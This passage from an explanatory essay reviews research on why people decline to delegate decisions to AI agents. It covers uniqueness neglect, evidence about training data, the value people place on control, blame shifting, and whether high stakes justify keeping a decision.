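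Neither test helps her if the test cases differ from her own. Of the 2,000 cases, 1,900 might have been ordinary and 100 unusual in the way hers is. The program could have got 1,748 of the ordinary cases right (92%) but only 52 of the unusual ones (52%), for a total of 1,800. The relevant result for her is 52 out of 100, with an interval of about 42% to 62%. She would do better to decide for herself, even though the published score is accurate and the test was large.

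So the useful evidence is how accurate the agent is on recent cases similar to the user's, compared with whoever would otherwise make the decision. Many consumer agents have no published figures of this kind. Users can then reasonably be unsure about the agent, but a large training set is hardly a reason for reassurance, and the agent won't necessarily do badly if its training set is small.

### The belief that one's own case is too unusual

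Many people suspect that a machine will treat them as an average person. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) called this concern "uniqueness neglect", the belief that an AI is less able than a human to account for a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances. In their experiments, people who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. The concern did not produce resistance when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

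The finding about other patients is a reason to doubt the belief that one's own case is an exception. If an AI is good enough for a stranger because the stranger's case is probably ordinary, then it is also good enough for most people who make that judgment, because their cases are ordinary too. Some patients are exceptions, but feeling unique is poor evidence of being one, since a person with an unusual life can still have a typical mole.

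Researchers disagree about how strongly the belief affects choices. Longoni and colleagues wrote that people resisted medical AI even when it performed better than the human provider. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reexamined three of the experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants had rated their preference between two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. When the second provider was an AI with a better record than the human, the average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, so on average participants preferred the AI. Accuracy affected the ratings two to three times as much as whether the second provider was a human or an AI.

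Both sides were partly right, because people preferred a better AI to a worse human, but less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse one. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), the original researchers said that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They described resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance. Resistance therefore makes people count an AI's record for less, but a good enough record can still outweigh it.

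Later work mostly fits this reading. In *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, patients preferred human doctors even though they knew that the AI was as accurate as an expert, partly because they doubted whether it would tailor treatment to their condition. An equally accurate AI has no advantage in accuracy to outweigh that doubt. A US survey experiment, *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, tested what happens when the AI is more accurate. Overall, 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. Hearing that studies had proved the AI more accurate than even specialists multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, enough to move someone from an even chance to about 60%. Hearing that clinic staff would interview them at length about their lifestyle, values and goals seems to have helped somewhat less, multiplying the odds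 by 1.27.

The worry may also be fairly mild when a doctor stays in charge. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Their agreement that their individual situation was being neglected averaged 3.24 out of 7 when an AI suggested a diagnosis to the doctor and 2.93 when it only highlighted features in the images, both below the midpoint. In a second experiment with 570 people, the difference appeared when the doctor looked at the AI's output and the medical images together, but not when the doctor examined the images first. Since the doctor always made the final decision, these experiments can't show how people would feel about an AI that diagnosed them alone.

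### How much an AI needs to know about a person

When a decision depends on taste, the AI should be tested on whether it chooses what the person would have chosen. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran such a test with 267 US adults. Each participant first made 13 choices between two lotteries. Some choices were easy because one lottery was plainly better, and others were close. Participants then wrote instructions describing their preferences while they could still see their earlier choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices of a similar kind.

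The researchers set up two Claude Opus 4.5 agents, using Anthropic's model, for each participant. One agent saw the participant's 13 past choices, and the other saw the participant's written instructions. Each agent then predicted the participant's 13 new choices, and its match rate is the share it predicted correctly. Participants had good reason to take the instructions seriously, because an agent's choices could determine their bonus. They did not know that the researchers would use the 13 new choices to judge the agents.

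| What the AI had to go on | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy past choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 past choices | 74% |

An agent with no data about a participant matched their choices well above the 50% expected from guessing, because people's preferences overlap. Giving the agent all 13 past choices raised the match rate by nine percentage points, or a little over one extra question out of 13. The objection "it knows nothing about me" is therefore weaker than it sounds in this setting, though some participants were clearly harder to predict than others.

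The type of data mattered as much as the amount. Two past choices between closely matched lotteries worked as well as the written instructions, and so did two choices from questions designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory, but two easy choices did not. Nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way, so the answer gives little information about the person. One occasion when the traveller paid extra for a quiet room would probably be more informative than ten when she chose the cheaper of two identical rooms.

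Written instructions did worse largely because people struggled to describe what they wanted. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent using that description reached 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the choices themselves. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546. An AI may therefore know too little about someone even after she has told it everything she thinks it needs.

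People with less consistent preferences were harder to predict. For example, someone might prefer a sure payment to an 80% chance of a larger one. If both chances are cut to a quarter, she must choose between a 25% chance of the smaller payment and a 20% chance of the larger. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, implies that she should still prefer the smaller payment, but many people switch. Each additional reversal similar to this one lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent with written instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are easier to infer from their choices than from their words.

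Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have preferred to keep the decision. The agent based on past choices did better for 46% of participants, the one based on written instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly above chance (p = 0.133). Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. Those who chose the agent based on written instructions expected it, on average, to do better than the other, but it did worse.

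This suggests that people can't easily tell by intuition whether an AI knows enough about them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two agents were often similar, and judging which is better may be harder than judging whether either is good enough. Even the agent with all 13 past choices differed from the participant about a quarter of the time. But it matched 99% of the easy choices and around 70% of the others, where the expected payoffs were often similar and a mismatch might cost little. It is also unclear how often participants would have repeated their own choices, because no lottery pair was repeated exactly.

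Lotteries leave less room for personal taste than music or clothes do. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that a generic AI agent choosing for people picked options about 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than the ones they picked for themselves. Personalizing the agent kept people more distinct from one another but narrowed the range of what each person got. A traveller who always stays in small hotels near the old town might get one every time, even on a trip when she would have liked a change. More data about her past doesn't necessarily fix this, and it won't persuade everyone to delegate, since fewer people in the lottery experiment delegated to an algorithm that imitated their own choices.

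### What happens when people learn about the data

Information about an algorithm's data changes some people's minds. In *Do People Like Algorithms?*, Sunstein and Reisch (2023) found that a very brief account of the data caused a large shift towards the algorithm from the roughly even split mentioned earlier, even when people also read about the human's experience. But at least a third of people seemed to have a firm preference that brief information did not affect. Sunstein and Reisch called these results highly preliminary, and their later article, *In Praise of Computation*, also reports that many people shift and many do not.

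*On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025), a larger study, found a smaller effect. It used nationally representative samples in six countries and ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority preferred a human decision-maker. A brief account of the algorithm's data reduced that majority by 11 percentage points, or by 8 points when people also read about the human's expertise. The researchers concluded that information alone has a relatively modest effect. Previous experience was more strongly related to people's preferences, and people who had good experiences with algorithms tended to favour the algorithm once they read about its data.

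A short description of the data is weak evidence that an algorithm is accurate, so it is not obvious that it should influence people. The same problem arises in an experiment by Ashoori and Weisz, in which 320 participants each rated two of 128 versions of a scenario. The AI either helped to set a prison sentence or plan meals, or did so alone. Some versions promised information about the AI's training and testing: the source and amount of data, and the AI's accuracy. Others said that none of this would be available. The promise raised the average trustworthiness rating from 2.0 to 2.4 on a four-point scale.

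Participants never saw the information, which could have shown that the data were poor. They may have taken the promise of openness as a good sign. One participant who got no such promise suspected that the developers were "hiding something." The promise also covered the data's source, amount and accuracy together, so it is unclear which mattered. One of the four statements in the trustworthiness scale concerned whether the decision-maker needed more information about how the AI had been trained and tested, which partly built the result into the measure. Still, ratings of the AI's technical competence rose by a similar amount, from 2.2 to 2.6.

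Ashoori and Weisz also varied who had trained the AI. Trustworthiness averaged 2.3 when a team of data scientists had trained it and 2.1 when an automated process had. The preference for human trainers was clearest when the AI made the decision alone. The effect was small, and who trained a system is at best an indirect clue to how well it works.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use information about data well by simulating a market of AI systems that differed in quality. The 330 participants faced 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a skin image showed cancer or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each question themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time. Poor ones, which had learned from bad data, were right only 15% of the time, far worse than guessing. Yet a third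 of the poor systems had a high accuracy score, just as a real product can do well on a benchmark but fail on its customers' cases.

Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw their accuracy scores. Seeing the scores did not noticeably change how often people delegated, but it improved their choice of system. When three of the ten systems were poor, people who saw the scores got about 1.2 more correct answers per ten questions. When six were poor, they got about 0.8 more, and when nine were poor, there was no reliable gain. The benefit disappeared because a high score no longer reliably indicated a good system. With three poor systems, seven of the eight with high scores were good, but with nine poor systems, only one of the four was, so someone who trusted a high score would usually choose a poor system.

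A final group of 30 people saw the quality of each system's data as well as its accuracy. Nine of the ten systems in their market were poor, but the information let them identify the good one with certainty. They delegated 57.7% of their decisions, while people in the same kind of market who lacked the information about data delegated about a third. Knowing that the data were good evidently made people much less reluctant to delegate. But they still kept 42% of the decisions, although the researchers expected them to get only about 55% right on their own, against the system's 90%. On average, each person lost the equivalent of about five correct answers out of 30 by doing so. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but the experiment did not separate them, and the group was small.

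People respond to other practical information too. A US consumer survey, Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, found that views of algorithms depended strongly on their accuracy, speed and cost. The survey covered decisions that organizations make about people, so the comparison is rough, but its findings fit the medical experiments in which a better record persuaded people.

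### When the doubt is sound

Doubt about the training data is a good reason to refuse when nobody has tested the system on cases like yours. It is also a good reason when your case has a feature that changes the right answer, and the system can't take that feature into account or it was rare in the training data. The same is true when the system learned from old records in a field that has since changed, or from past decisions you think were wrong. In matters of taste, the doubt is sound if the system has no information that distinguishes you from other people and they would choose differently.

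When a decision has a right answer, doubts about the training data should give way if the system has done better than the person who would otherwise decide, on at least a few hundred recent cases of the same kind. When there is no right answer, the traveller can test how well the agent predicts choices she has already made, preferably difficult ones. If it gets nine out of ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy still runs from about 60% to 98%, so she might first let it book something she can cancel. Even an impressive description of the training data can't replace either test. If she has seen good results on cases like hers and still wants to book the trip herself, her reason is probably something other than a lack of data.

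## Why keep a decision that the AI might make better?

A traveller may want to book her own trip even after seeing an AI agent book good trips for people like her. Perhaps she wants the choice to be hers, even if the agent would choose better. Or she may want to answer for the result, so that if her father hates the hotel, he complains to her. These motives often occur together, but a person can have one without the other. For example, a voter in a secret ballot makes a choice without having to answer to anyone for it. A minister has to answer for her staff's decisions, including those she had no part in.

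Each motive also has an opposite. Some people dislike choosing and would pay to avoid it, and many would be glad if someone else took the blame. A delegation rate alone combines people with opposite motives.

### Wanting control or expecting a better result

Someone who turns down a better decision-maker may simply believe that she is the better one. Economists try to separate that belief from a taste for control. In simplified form, the model that Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), use for this purpose splits the value of keeping a decision into two parts:

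value of keeping the decision = B + d

Here B is how much better she expects the outcome to be if she chooses, and d is the value she places on choosing for its own sake. B is negative if she thinks the delegate would do better, and d is negative if she dislikes choosing. She keeps the decision if B + d is greater than the price of keeping it.

Suppose an AI could invest her savings for an expected profit of £100. She expects £90 if she invests them herself, but she does so anyway. B is then −£10, so d must be at least £10. By keeping the decision she gives up £10 of expected profit, which is a control premium of 10%. If she would hand the decision over once the AI's expected profit reached £110, the most she would pay for control is £20. But if she had expected £105 from her own choices, she would not have thought she was giving up any profit by keeping the decision. She might be overestimating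 her ability, but that would be overconfidence rather than a taste for control.

Measuring the premium therefore requires knowing what people believe. In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler had participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's, and separately estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. The method's weakness is its reliance on these estimates. A participant who understated her confidence when asked would seem to be paying for control even if she cared only about money.

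### Putting a price on the right to choose

Freundt and colleagues avoided the problem by giving people a choice in which B was zero. They first found two options that a person liked equally, then asked how much she would pay to choose between them.

The options were lotteries. Lottery A gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600, for an average of 1,350. Lottery B gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which a computer changed from one question to the next. Over ten questions, the computer narrowed down the prize at which the person switched from A to B. For example, someone might choose A when the larger prize was 2,200 points and B when it was 2,400, and later questions might place the switch at about 2,300. She would then like A about as much as B with a larger prize of 2,300.

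In the next stage, she would receive one of these two lotteries. Either she chose which one, or another participant chose for her, for a fixed fee that didn't depend on his choice. She had no practical reason to care who chose. The computer then made ten offers at different prices. In some she had to pay to choose for herself, and in others she received a bonus for it. If she would pay 60 points but not 80, her premium for choosing is about 70 points, or 5% of lottery A's average payoff. If she turned down a bonus of 50 points for choosing, she must value delegation at more than 50.

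Among the 1,422 people in the main analysis, 53.8% valued choosing for its own sake and would pay to do it, 27.1% found it a burden and would pay to avoid it, and 19.1% were indifferent. The average premium for choosing was 67 points, about 5% of the lottery's average payoff. People who liked choosing would pay 14% on average, and those who disliked it would pay 9% to avoid it.

The taste was weak for most people. The median premium was only 12 points, less than 1% of the lottery's average payoff, and ten points were worth less than a penny. A minority with strong tastes pulled the average up. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Swiss students for higher stakes, the average premium was 43 points and the median zero, although 45.5% would still pay something to choose.

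These results depend on people being indifferent between the lotteries, since otherwise choosing would have had a practical use. The evidence for indifference is good. Of the 743 people who kept the choice and then had to make it, 49.3% took lottery A and 50.7% took lottery B. The average premium was 5.6% among the half of the sample who had answered most consistently in the first stage, slightly above the overall figure. The researchers estimated that, for this half, any remaining practical benefit of choosing was under 1% of the lottery's value.

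A dislike of chance is harder to rule out. A stranger's pick between two equally good lotteries is much like a random draw to the person delegating, and she may dislike random draws. Freundt and colleagues therefore ran a version with 195 people in which a coin toss replaced the delegate. The average premium fell by half, to 33 points, and 46.7% of people would still pay to choose. This suggests that some of the premium comes from not wanting another person to decide. The researchers can't say how much of the rest comes from a wish for autonomy and how much from a dislike of randomness.

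Nobody in this research could delegate to an AI. If people pay partly to avoid being subject to someone else's will, they may pay less to avoid a program, which would fit Hüholt and Szech's finding that more people delegated to an AI than to a person. But unlike a coin, an AI selects an option for some reason, and Freundt and colleagues point out that people could in principle mind a machine more than they mind a human.

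Some participants in the experiment also completed standard psychological questionnaires, including one on how much they desire control. None of the scores had a significant relationship with the premium. This is partly because most of the questionnaires measure how much control people feel they have rather than how much they want, and because questionnaire answers often correlate weakly with paid choices. Still, someone who says she likes to be in charge may not be willing to pay anything for it.

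### Control when the delegate is an AI

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) tested how much refusal has to do with AI in particular by offering the same participants both an AI delegate and a human one. They ran one experiment on hiring and one on forecasting, both with real payoffs. Participants used both delegates too little, even after learning that the delegates performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

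The researchers conclude that aversion to algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions. The comparison supports the first half well, because distrust of AI can't explain why people turned down the human even more often, but it supports the second half less firmly. A participant who knew that the delegate did better on average could still have refused both delegates because she believed she was an exception. Researchers would need something like the indifference method to distinguish her from a person who simply likes to choose.

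People may want some control, but not very much. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked participants to choose whether an algorithm or a human expert would act for them. Each option either gave the participant the final say or didn't, and had a better or worse expected outcome. The expected return was 3% or 21% in the investing experiments, and the match accuracy was 75% or 95% in the dating experiment. Participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale from the human to the algorithm. The table shows how many points each feature of the algorithm moved their preference toward it.

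| Experiment | Participants | Better outcome | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing part of one's income, imagined | 211 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Investing £1, with real payment | 210 | 2.0 | No significant effect |
| Finding a date, imagined | 210 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

In finance, participants readily gave up the final say for a higher return, and when real money was involved, having the final say made no detectable difference. In dating, the final say mattered more than accuracy. The average preference was 5.55, clearly favoring the algorithm, when only the algorithm offered the final say, and 2.22 when only the human did.

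The sizes of these effects depend partly on the numbers the researchers chose. The gap between a 3% and a 21% return is very large, and participants might have cared more about the final say if the choice had been between 9% and 11%. A veto over a one-minute investment of £1 is also worth very little. The contrast between dating and imagined investing is more informative, because participants only imagined the outcome in both cases. Someone given a wrong match has to sit through the date, and may not accept anyone else's measure of accuracy. Every option in these experiments was a delegate, so the results show which delegate people prefer, but not how many would have preferred to have none.

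Earlier work had suggested that a small amount of control makes people much more willing to use a model. When Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust a model's forecasts, many more chose the model over their own forecasts, and they earned more as a result. How much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference.

Such a strong effect is hard to reconcile with the £1 investment, where a full veto had no significant effect. One possible explanation is that Dietvorst's participants were giving up their own forecasts, and being able to adjust the model let them keep part of what they were losing. Schaap and Bosse's participants had no decision of their own to give up and only chose who would make it. If so, the option to adjust or veto will do most to persuade people who are used to deciding for themselves.

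Managers face this question on behalf of their companies. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarizes a 2026 working paper by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning, who surveyed 199 founders of technology startups in North America. Two-thirds of the companies sold a product or service with generative AI in it, so most of the founders already worked with the technology. The founders estimated how often an AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled human, then said how likely they were to give the work to a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. The average likelihood was 74.2% for the combination, 42.2% for the human alone, and 39.3% for the AI alone.

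Founders who thought more highly of the AI were more willing to let it work alone, but founders with similar opinions of it still differed widely in their willingness. The researchers also showed a random half of the founders optimistic information about AI's performance and the other half pessimistic information. The optimistic information raised founders' estimates of what the AI could do by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to let it work alone by about 4. Even after this update, beliefs about performance explained only a minority of the variation in willingness to delegate.

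Some of the remaining variation may reflect practical concerns rather than a taste for control. A founder who rejects the AI usually has an employee answer customers instead, so she delegates the work either way. She may worry about the company's reputation, how it would recover from an error, or whether anyone in the company would learn what customers complain about. These practical reasons belong in B even though they have nothing to do with how many inquiries the AI gets right. The survey shows that capability isn't enough to make people delegate, but it can't show that the remaining variation is all d.

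### Passing on the blame

In Hüholt and Szech's experiment, people who kept the donation decision reported a stronger wish for responsibility than those who delegated it. But there is more experimental evidence of people trying to get rid of responsibility than of people trying to keep it.

*Shifting the Blame* (2012), by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, describes the best-known experiment. One participant could divide money fairly among four people, choose a division that favoured himself and a second participant at the expense of the other two, or let the second participant choose. The two who stood to lose could then punish. If the second participant chose the unfair division, they punished mainly him, even though the first had delegated the choice and also profited from it. Delegating therefore protected the first participant from blame, and the researchers found that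 this was a strong motive to delegate.

An AI can't suffer a punishment, so it isn't obvious that it can take the blame as a person can. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports that many people treat it as if it could. In its experiment on dividing $10, ChatGPT made the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, and participants who chose to involve it gave away significantly less money. People who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. Another group had an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, which helps to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of having any intermediary.

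People with a more generous disposition were significantly more likely to choose to involve ChatGPT, presumably because they felt worse about keeping the money and so had more to gain from an intermediary. Selfish people choosing ChatGPT more often therefore doesn't seem to explain the smaller gifts, which makes responsibility shifting the more convincing explanation. The result also means that wanting to behave well doesn't ensure that a person will keep a moral decision for herself.

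How much a person has to specify also seems to matter. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which people reported the result of a die roll and could earn more by lying. When they reported it themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, and around half when they selected the data to train it. When they set the machine a goal, more than 84% were dishonest. Someone who asks for high profits can tell herself that the machine chose the method, an excuse she wouldn't have if she had told it to "report a six" whatever the roll. An AI agent that accepts vague instructions would appeal to people who want that excuse.

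RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* reports that people who acted through an AI made more generous choices in a game of dividing money, but cooperated less in three other games. Participants had full control over their agents, through rules, goals, training data or written prompts. Stating a policy in advance may encourage people to think about what is fair, while acting through an intermediary may let them avoid thinking about it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task, so the smaller gifts in the ChatGPT experiment are not a general rule.

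A wish to avoid responsibility might also explain why the decision-makers in Freisinger and Schneider's layoff experiment were relatively open to using an AI, though they may simply have thought it would be fairer.

### Paying to avoid a trivial choice

People also avoid decisions when nobody else would be harmed or could blame them. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) gave 789 people in the UK sets of choices between lotteries with real payoffs. For the last choice in each set, participants could copy one of five earlier participants for a fee of 10 pence or £1. The delegates were human, but one of the tasks is very useful for understanding why people refuse to delegate in general.

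In this trivial task, the two lotteries were identical except that one paid out more on heads and the other on tails. Skill could not help, so a person who cared only about money would never pay a delegate. Yet 54% of participants who saw the delegates' ratings for skill and risk, but not their past earnings, delegated the choice when the fee was 10 pence, and 44% when it was £1. In a complex task, dividing money among six lotteries, the figures were 71% and 60%.

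Freer and colleagues attribute the delegation of trivial choices mainly to blame shifting, a term they use broadly for avoiding a decision when doing so has no practical benefit. Here, people would be avoiding blame from themselves. If the coin lands on heads, a person who picked tails may regret it, while one who copied a stranger can feel that the mistake wasn't hers. People who scored higher on a questionnaire item about shifting blame delegated somewhat more.

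To check whether people were just saving effort, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 200 participants had to complete every task themselves before they could delegate the last one, so delegating only added work. Delegation fell by about 7 percentage points, a marginally significant drop. Confusion doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since the third of participants who answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt behaved much like everyone else. But participants had received £1 at the start, enough to cover the fee, and may not have thought of it as their own money. They also paid the fee only if the computer drew that set of tasks for payment, which happened one time in three.

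These results seem to be the opposite of those of Freundt and colleagues, who also gave people options of equal value but found that only about a quarter would pay not to choose. Freer and colleagues note a similar conflict between their results and earlier studies in which people kept decisions even when delegating would have earned them more. They suggest that incentives, timing and what people know about the delegate may explain it. The difference may also arise because delegating in their experiment was itself a choice. A participant who picked one of five people by their ratings may have felt more in control than one who picked heads or tails. If so, a user who can select and configure her AI agent would feel she gives up less control than one who has to accept the agent that comes with her phone.

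Freer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Holzmeister and others in which investors could delegate to a human or an algorithm. The investors delegated most often to the algorithm, and those who said they tended to shift blame delegated more. These findings are consistent with people using an algorithm to avoid responsibility, but the investors may have chosen it for its competence.

Some people habitually leave decisions to others, which psychologists call buckpassing. The questionnaire that measures it includes statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave this questionnaire to 810 volunteers, who then judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, they could ask to see ChatGPT's answer, and then its explanation. The researchers had made four of the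 ten answers wrong and had warned participants that the AI could make mistakes.

People with high buckpassing scores asked for the AI's answer 33% of the time, compared with 25% for those with low scores. They also spent less time reading its explanations and said they relied on it more. But the difference in how often they asked was modest, and even the high scorers judged two-thirds of the statements without seeing the AI's answer. That answer was only advice, because participants still had to submit one themselves. They could press a button to submit the AI's decision, but hardly anyone did.

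Relying on the AI was risky in this task. When its answer was wrong, participants who looked at it were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who didn't. When the AI was correct, the figures were 90% and 84%. People probably looked more often at the AI's answer when they found a statement difficult, so its mistakes may not have caused the whole gap. But a person who consults an AI because she dislikes deciding is poorly placed to notice when it is wrong, so the concern for her is relying on AI too much rather than refusing it too often.

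### How to tell the motives apart in one person

The same traveller may want to choose her hotel and also want someone else to take the blame for it. Her answer to an ordinary offer to delegate shows only the combined effect of these two wishes. Let d be the value she places on choosing and r the value she places on answering for the result, which is negative if she would rather not. If the agent is exactly as good as she is, she keeps the decision when d + r is greater than the price. Someone who cares little about either might therefore give the same answer as someone whose strong wish to choose is offset by an equally strong wish to avoid blame.

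A researcher could separate the value people place on choosing from the value they place on answering for the choice by varying who will learn that they decided. Suppose a woman is booking a room for her father, and an AI agent would choose as well as she would. She would pay £4 to choose the room herself if he will never find out who chose it, but only £1 if he will. Choosing is then worth £4 to her, and answering to him is worth −£3. Another traveller would pay £1 in private and £4 if her father will know, so choosing is worth £1 to her and being the person who answers for it is worth £3. A study that asked only about the public version would record £1 for the first woman and £4 for the second, and might wrongly conclude that the second cares more about control.

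A person who keeps a decision may also want the credit but not the blame. A researcher could test this by comparing a pleasant decision, such as choosing a restaurant for the family, with an unpleasant one, such as choosing which of two cousins gets the room without a window. Someone who wants responsibility would keep both decisions. If she keeps the restaurant choice but leaves the room choice to the agent, she wants responsibility only when it is pleasant, even though she could honestly say that she wanted it for the restaurant.

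This test doesn't rule out regret, because she still knows what she chose even if her father doesn't. If she would regret a bad choice that nobody else knew about, as participants with the trivial lotteries may have done, that regret would count as part of d. A further version could ensure that she never learns what the other room was like. If that makes her more willing to choose, she was probably avoiding regret. None of the studies described here has put the same people through all of these versions, so it is unknown how many people who refuse to delegate want to choose and how many want to be accountable for the choice.

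### Is control good in itself or a costly habit?

Many philosophers and psychologists think that deciding for oneself is part of a good life, whether or not it leads to better results. Freundt and colleagues trace the idea to John Stuart Mill, who counted liberty among the elements of well-being. They also cite the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which holds that a person's quality of life depends on her freedom to choose as well as on the outcome. Self-determination theory in psychology treats autonomy as a basic need. On any of these views, a traveller who pays a little more for a trip she planned herself gets something of value for the extra money.

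People may also stay able to make decisions by making them. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes two parts of autonomy within a particular field that decision-support AI could affect: skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgments, and authentic value-formation, which is the capacity to develop values and preferences that are really one's own. A traveller who leaves every trip to an AI agent for ten years may no longer be able to tell whether it books well. She may also never find out that she likes night trains, because people often discover what they want by choosing something and seeing how it turns out. The benefits of choosing for herself come later and don't appear when one booking is compared with another.

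The opposing view is that control is mostly an expensive habit. People's willingness to pay for it doesn't show that it is good for them. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their method reveals what a person wants once someone has offered to take the decision away, and she might have been better off if another person had picked a lottery without asking. The offer itself may make her feel that she has something to defend.

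The size of the premium matters too. If the AI would earn £100, as before, but the investor would earn only £80 and values control at 5% of the AI's profit, keeping the decision gives her £5 worth of satisfaction and loses her £20, so she is worse off by her own standards. People in Erlei and colleagues' simulated market also lost a lot by keeping decisions from a system they could tell was good. A preference for control as mild as the one in the lottery experiment could hardly explain so large a loss, and overconfidence seems a more likely cause. If so, many people who say they like to decide are giving up far more money to do it than they would knowingly agree to. The quarter or so who dislike choosing lose both money and satisfaction when they keep a decision from a better AI out of a sense of duty.

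Both sides may be right about different amounts of delegation. Freundt and colleagues suggest that autonomy could be like other goods, which people value less as they get more of them. Someone who makes dozens of decisions a day would then lose little by giving up one. Their experiment measures how much people who already have plenty of choices value one more, so it can't show how much they would value the last few if agents had taken over the rest. The skills that Buijsman and colleagues describe follow a similar pattern, because a traveller doesn't need to book every trip to remain a good judge of hotels. She could plan one or two trips a year herself and let the agent handle the rest, which would take little effort and still let her notice if the agent got worse.

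## Do high stakes justify refusing?

Many people who would let an AI choose a restaurant would not let it choose a medical treatment. In *Position* (2026), a paper about making AI reason more like people, participants listed tasks they considered high-stakes or low-stakes. The words "medical," "treatment" and "car" came up often for high stakes, and "movie," "restaurant" and "dinner" for low. Participants also rated how much various qualities of an AI would affect their trust in it, and most qualities mattered more when the stakes were high. It makes sense to choose a decision-maker more carefully when a mistake would do more harm, but someone who chooses carefully may still choose the AI.

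### The missing premise

Suppose the traveller's father has a heart condition, and she has to decide whether he is fit to fly to the wedding. She thinks, "The stakes are high, so I should decide." Written out, her argument is:

1. A wrong decision could do serious harm.
2. When a wrong decision could do serious harm, whoever is likely to do the least harm should make it.
3. Therefore, I should decide.

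The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that she makes mistakes less often than the AI or that her mistakes do less harm. She should decide if that is true, but if it is false, the first two premises are a reason to delegate.

The missing premise is easy to overlook because high stakes make people think of the harm an AI could do. But the traveller could also put her father in hospital by making a mistake herself.

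She could reject the second premise instead. Some people believe that certain decisions, such as whether to turn off a relative's life support, belong to the family even if someone else would decide better. That is a serious position, but it is about who has the right to decide, so a person can hold it without knowing who makes more mistakes.

### How much an error has to cost

The missing premise can be turned into a rule for when delegation pays:

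gain from delegating = (h − a) × L − c

Here h is the person's own error rate, a is the AI's error rate, L is the loss from an error, and c is the value she puts on control, in the same units as L. Delegating is better for her when the gain is positive.

Suppose a person errs 15% of the time, an AI errs 10% of the time, and keeping control is worth $2 to her. Delegating lowers the chance of an error by five percentage points, so on average it saves her 5% of what an error costs. If an error costs $40, that saving equals the $2 she loses in control. If an error costs $20, delegating saves her only $1 on average, and she should keep the decision. If an error costs $4,000, delegating saves her $200 on average, far more than control is worth to her. Higher stakes therefore favour the more accurate party. If the error rates were reversed, higher stakes would strengthen her case for deciding herself.

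People may value control more when a decision is important, but higher stakes favour refusing a more accurate AI only if the value of control grows faster than the possible loss. If control were always worth 5% of the possible loss, it would exactly balance the AI's advantage of five percentage points, whatever the stakes. There is little evidence that the value of control grows faster than the loss. In the lottery experiments that measured the control premium, people playing for higher stakes did not give up more points to choose for themselves.

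The rule also helps explain why people often delegate chores but keep important decisions for themselves. Suppose the AI errs 15% of the time and the traveller 10%, but delegating saves her $5 worth of time. After subtracting $2 for the control she gives up, she gains $3 from delegating but loses an average of 5% of L, so she should delegate when an error costs less than $60 and decide for herself when it costs more. Delegating only low-stakes tasks therefore makes sense only if the person makes fewer mistakes than the AI, which may be true.

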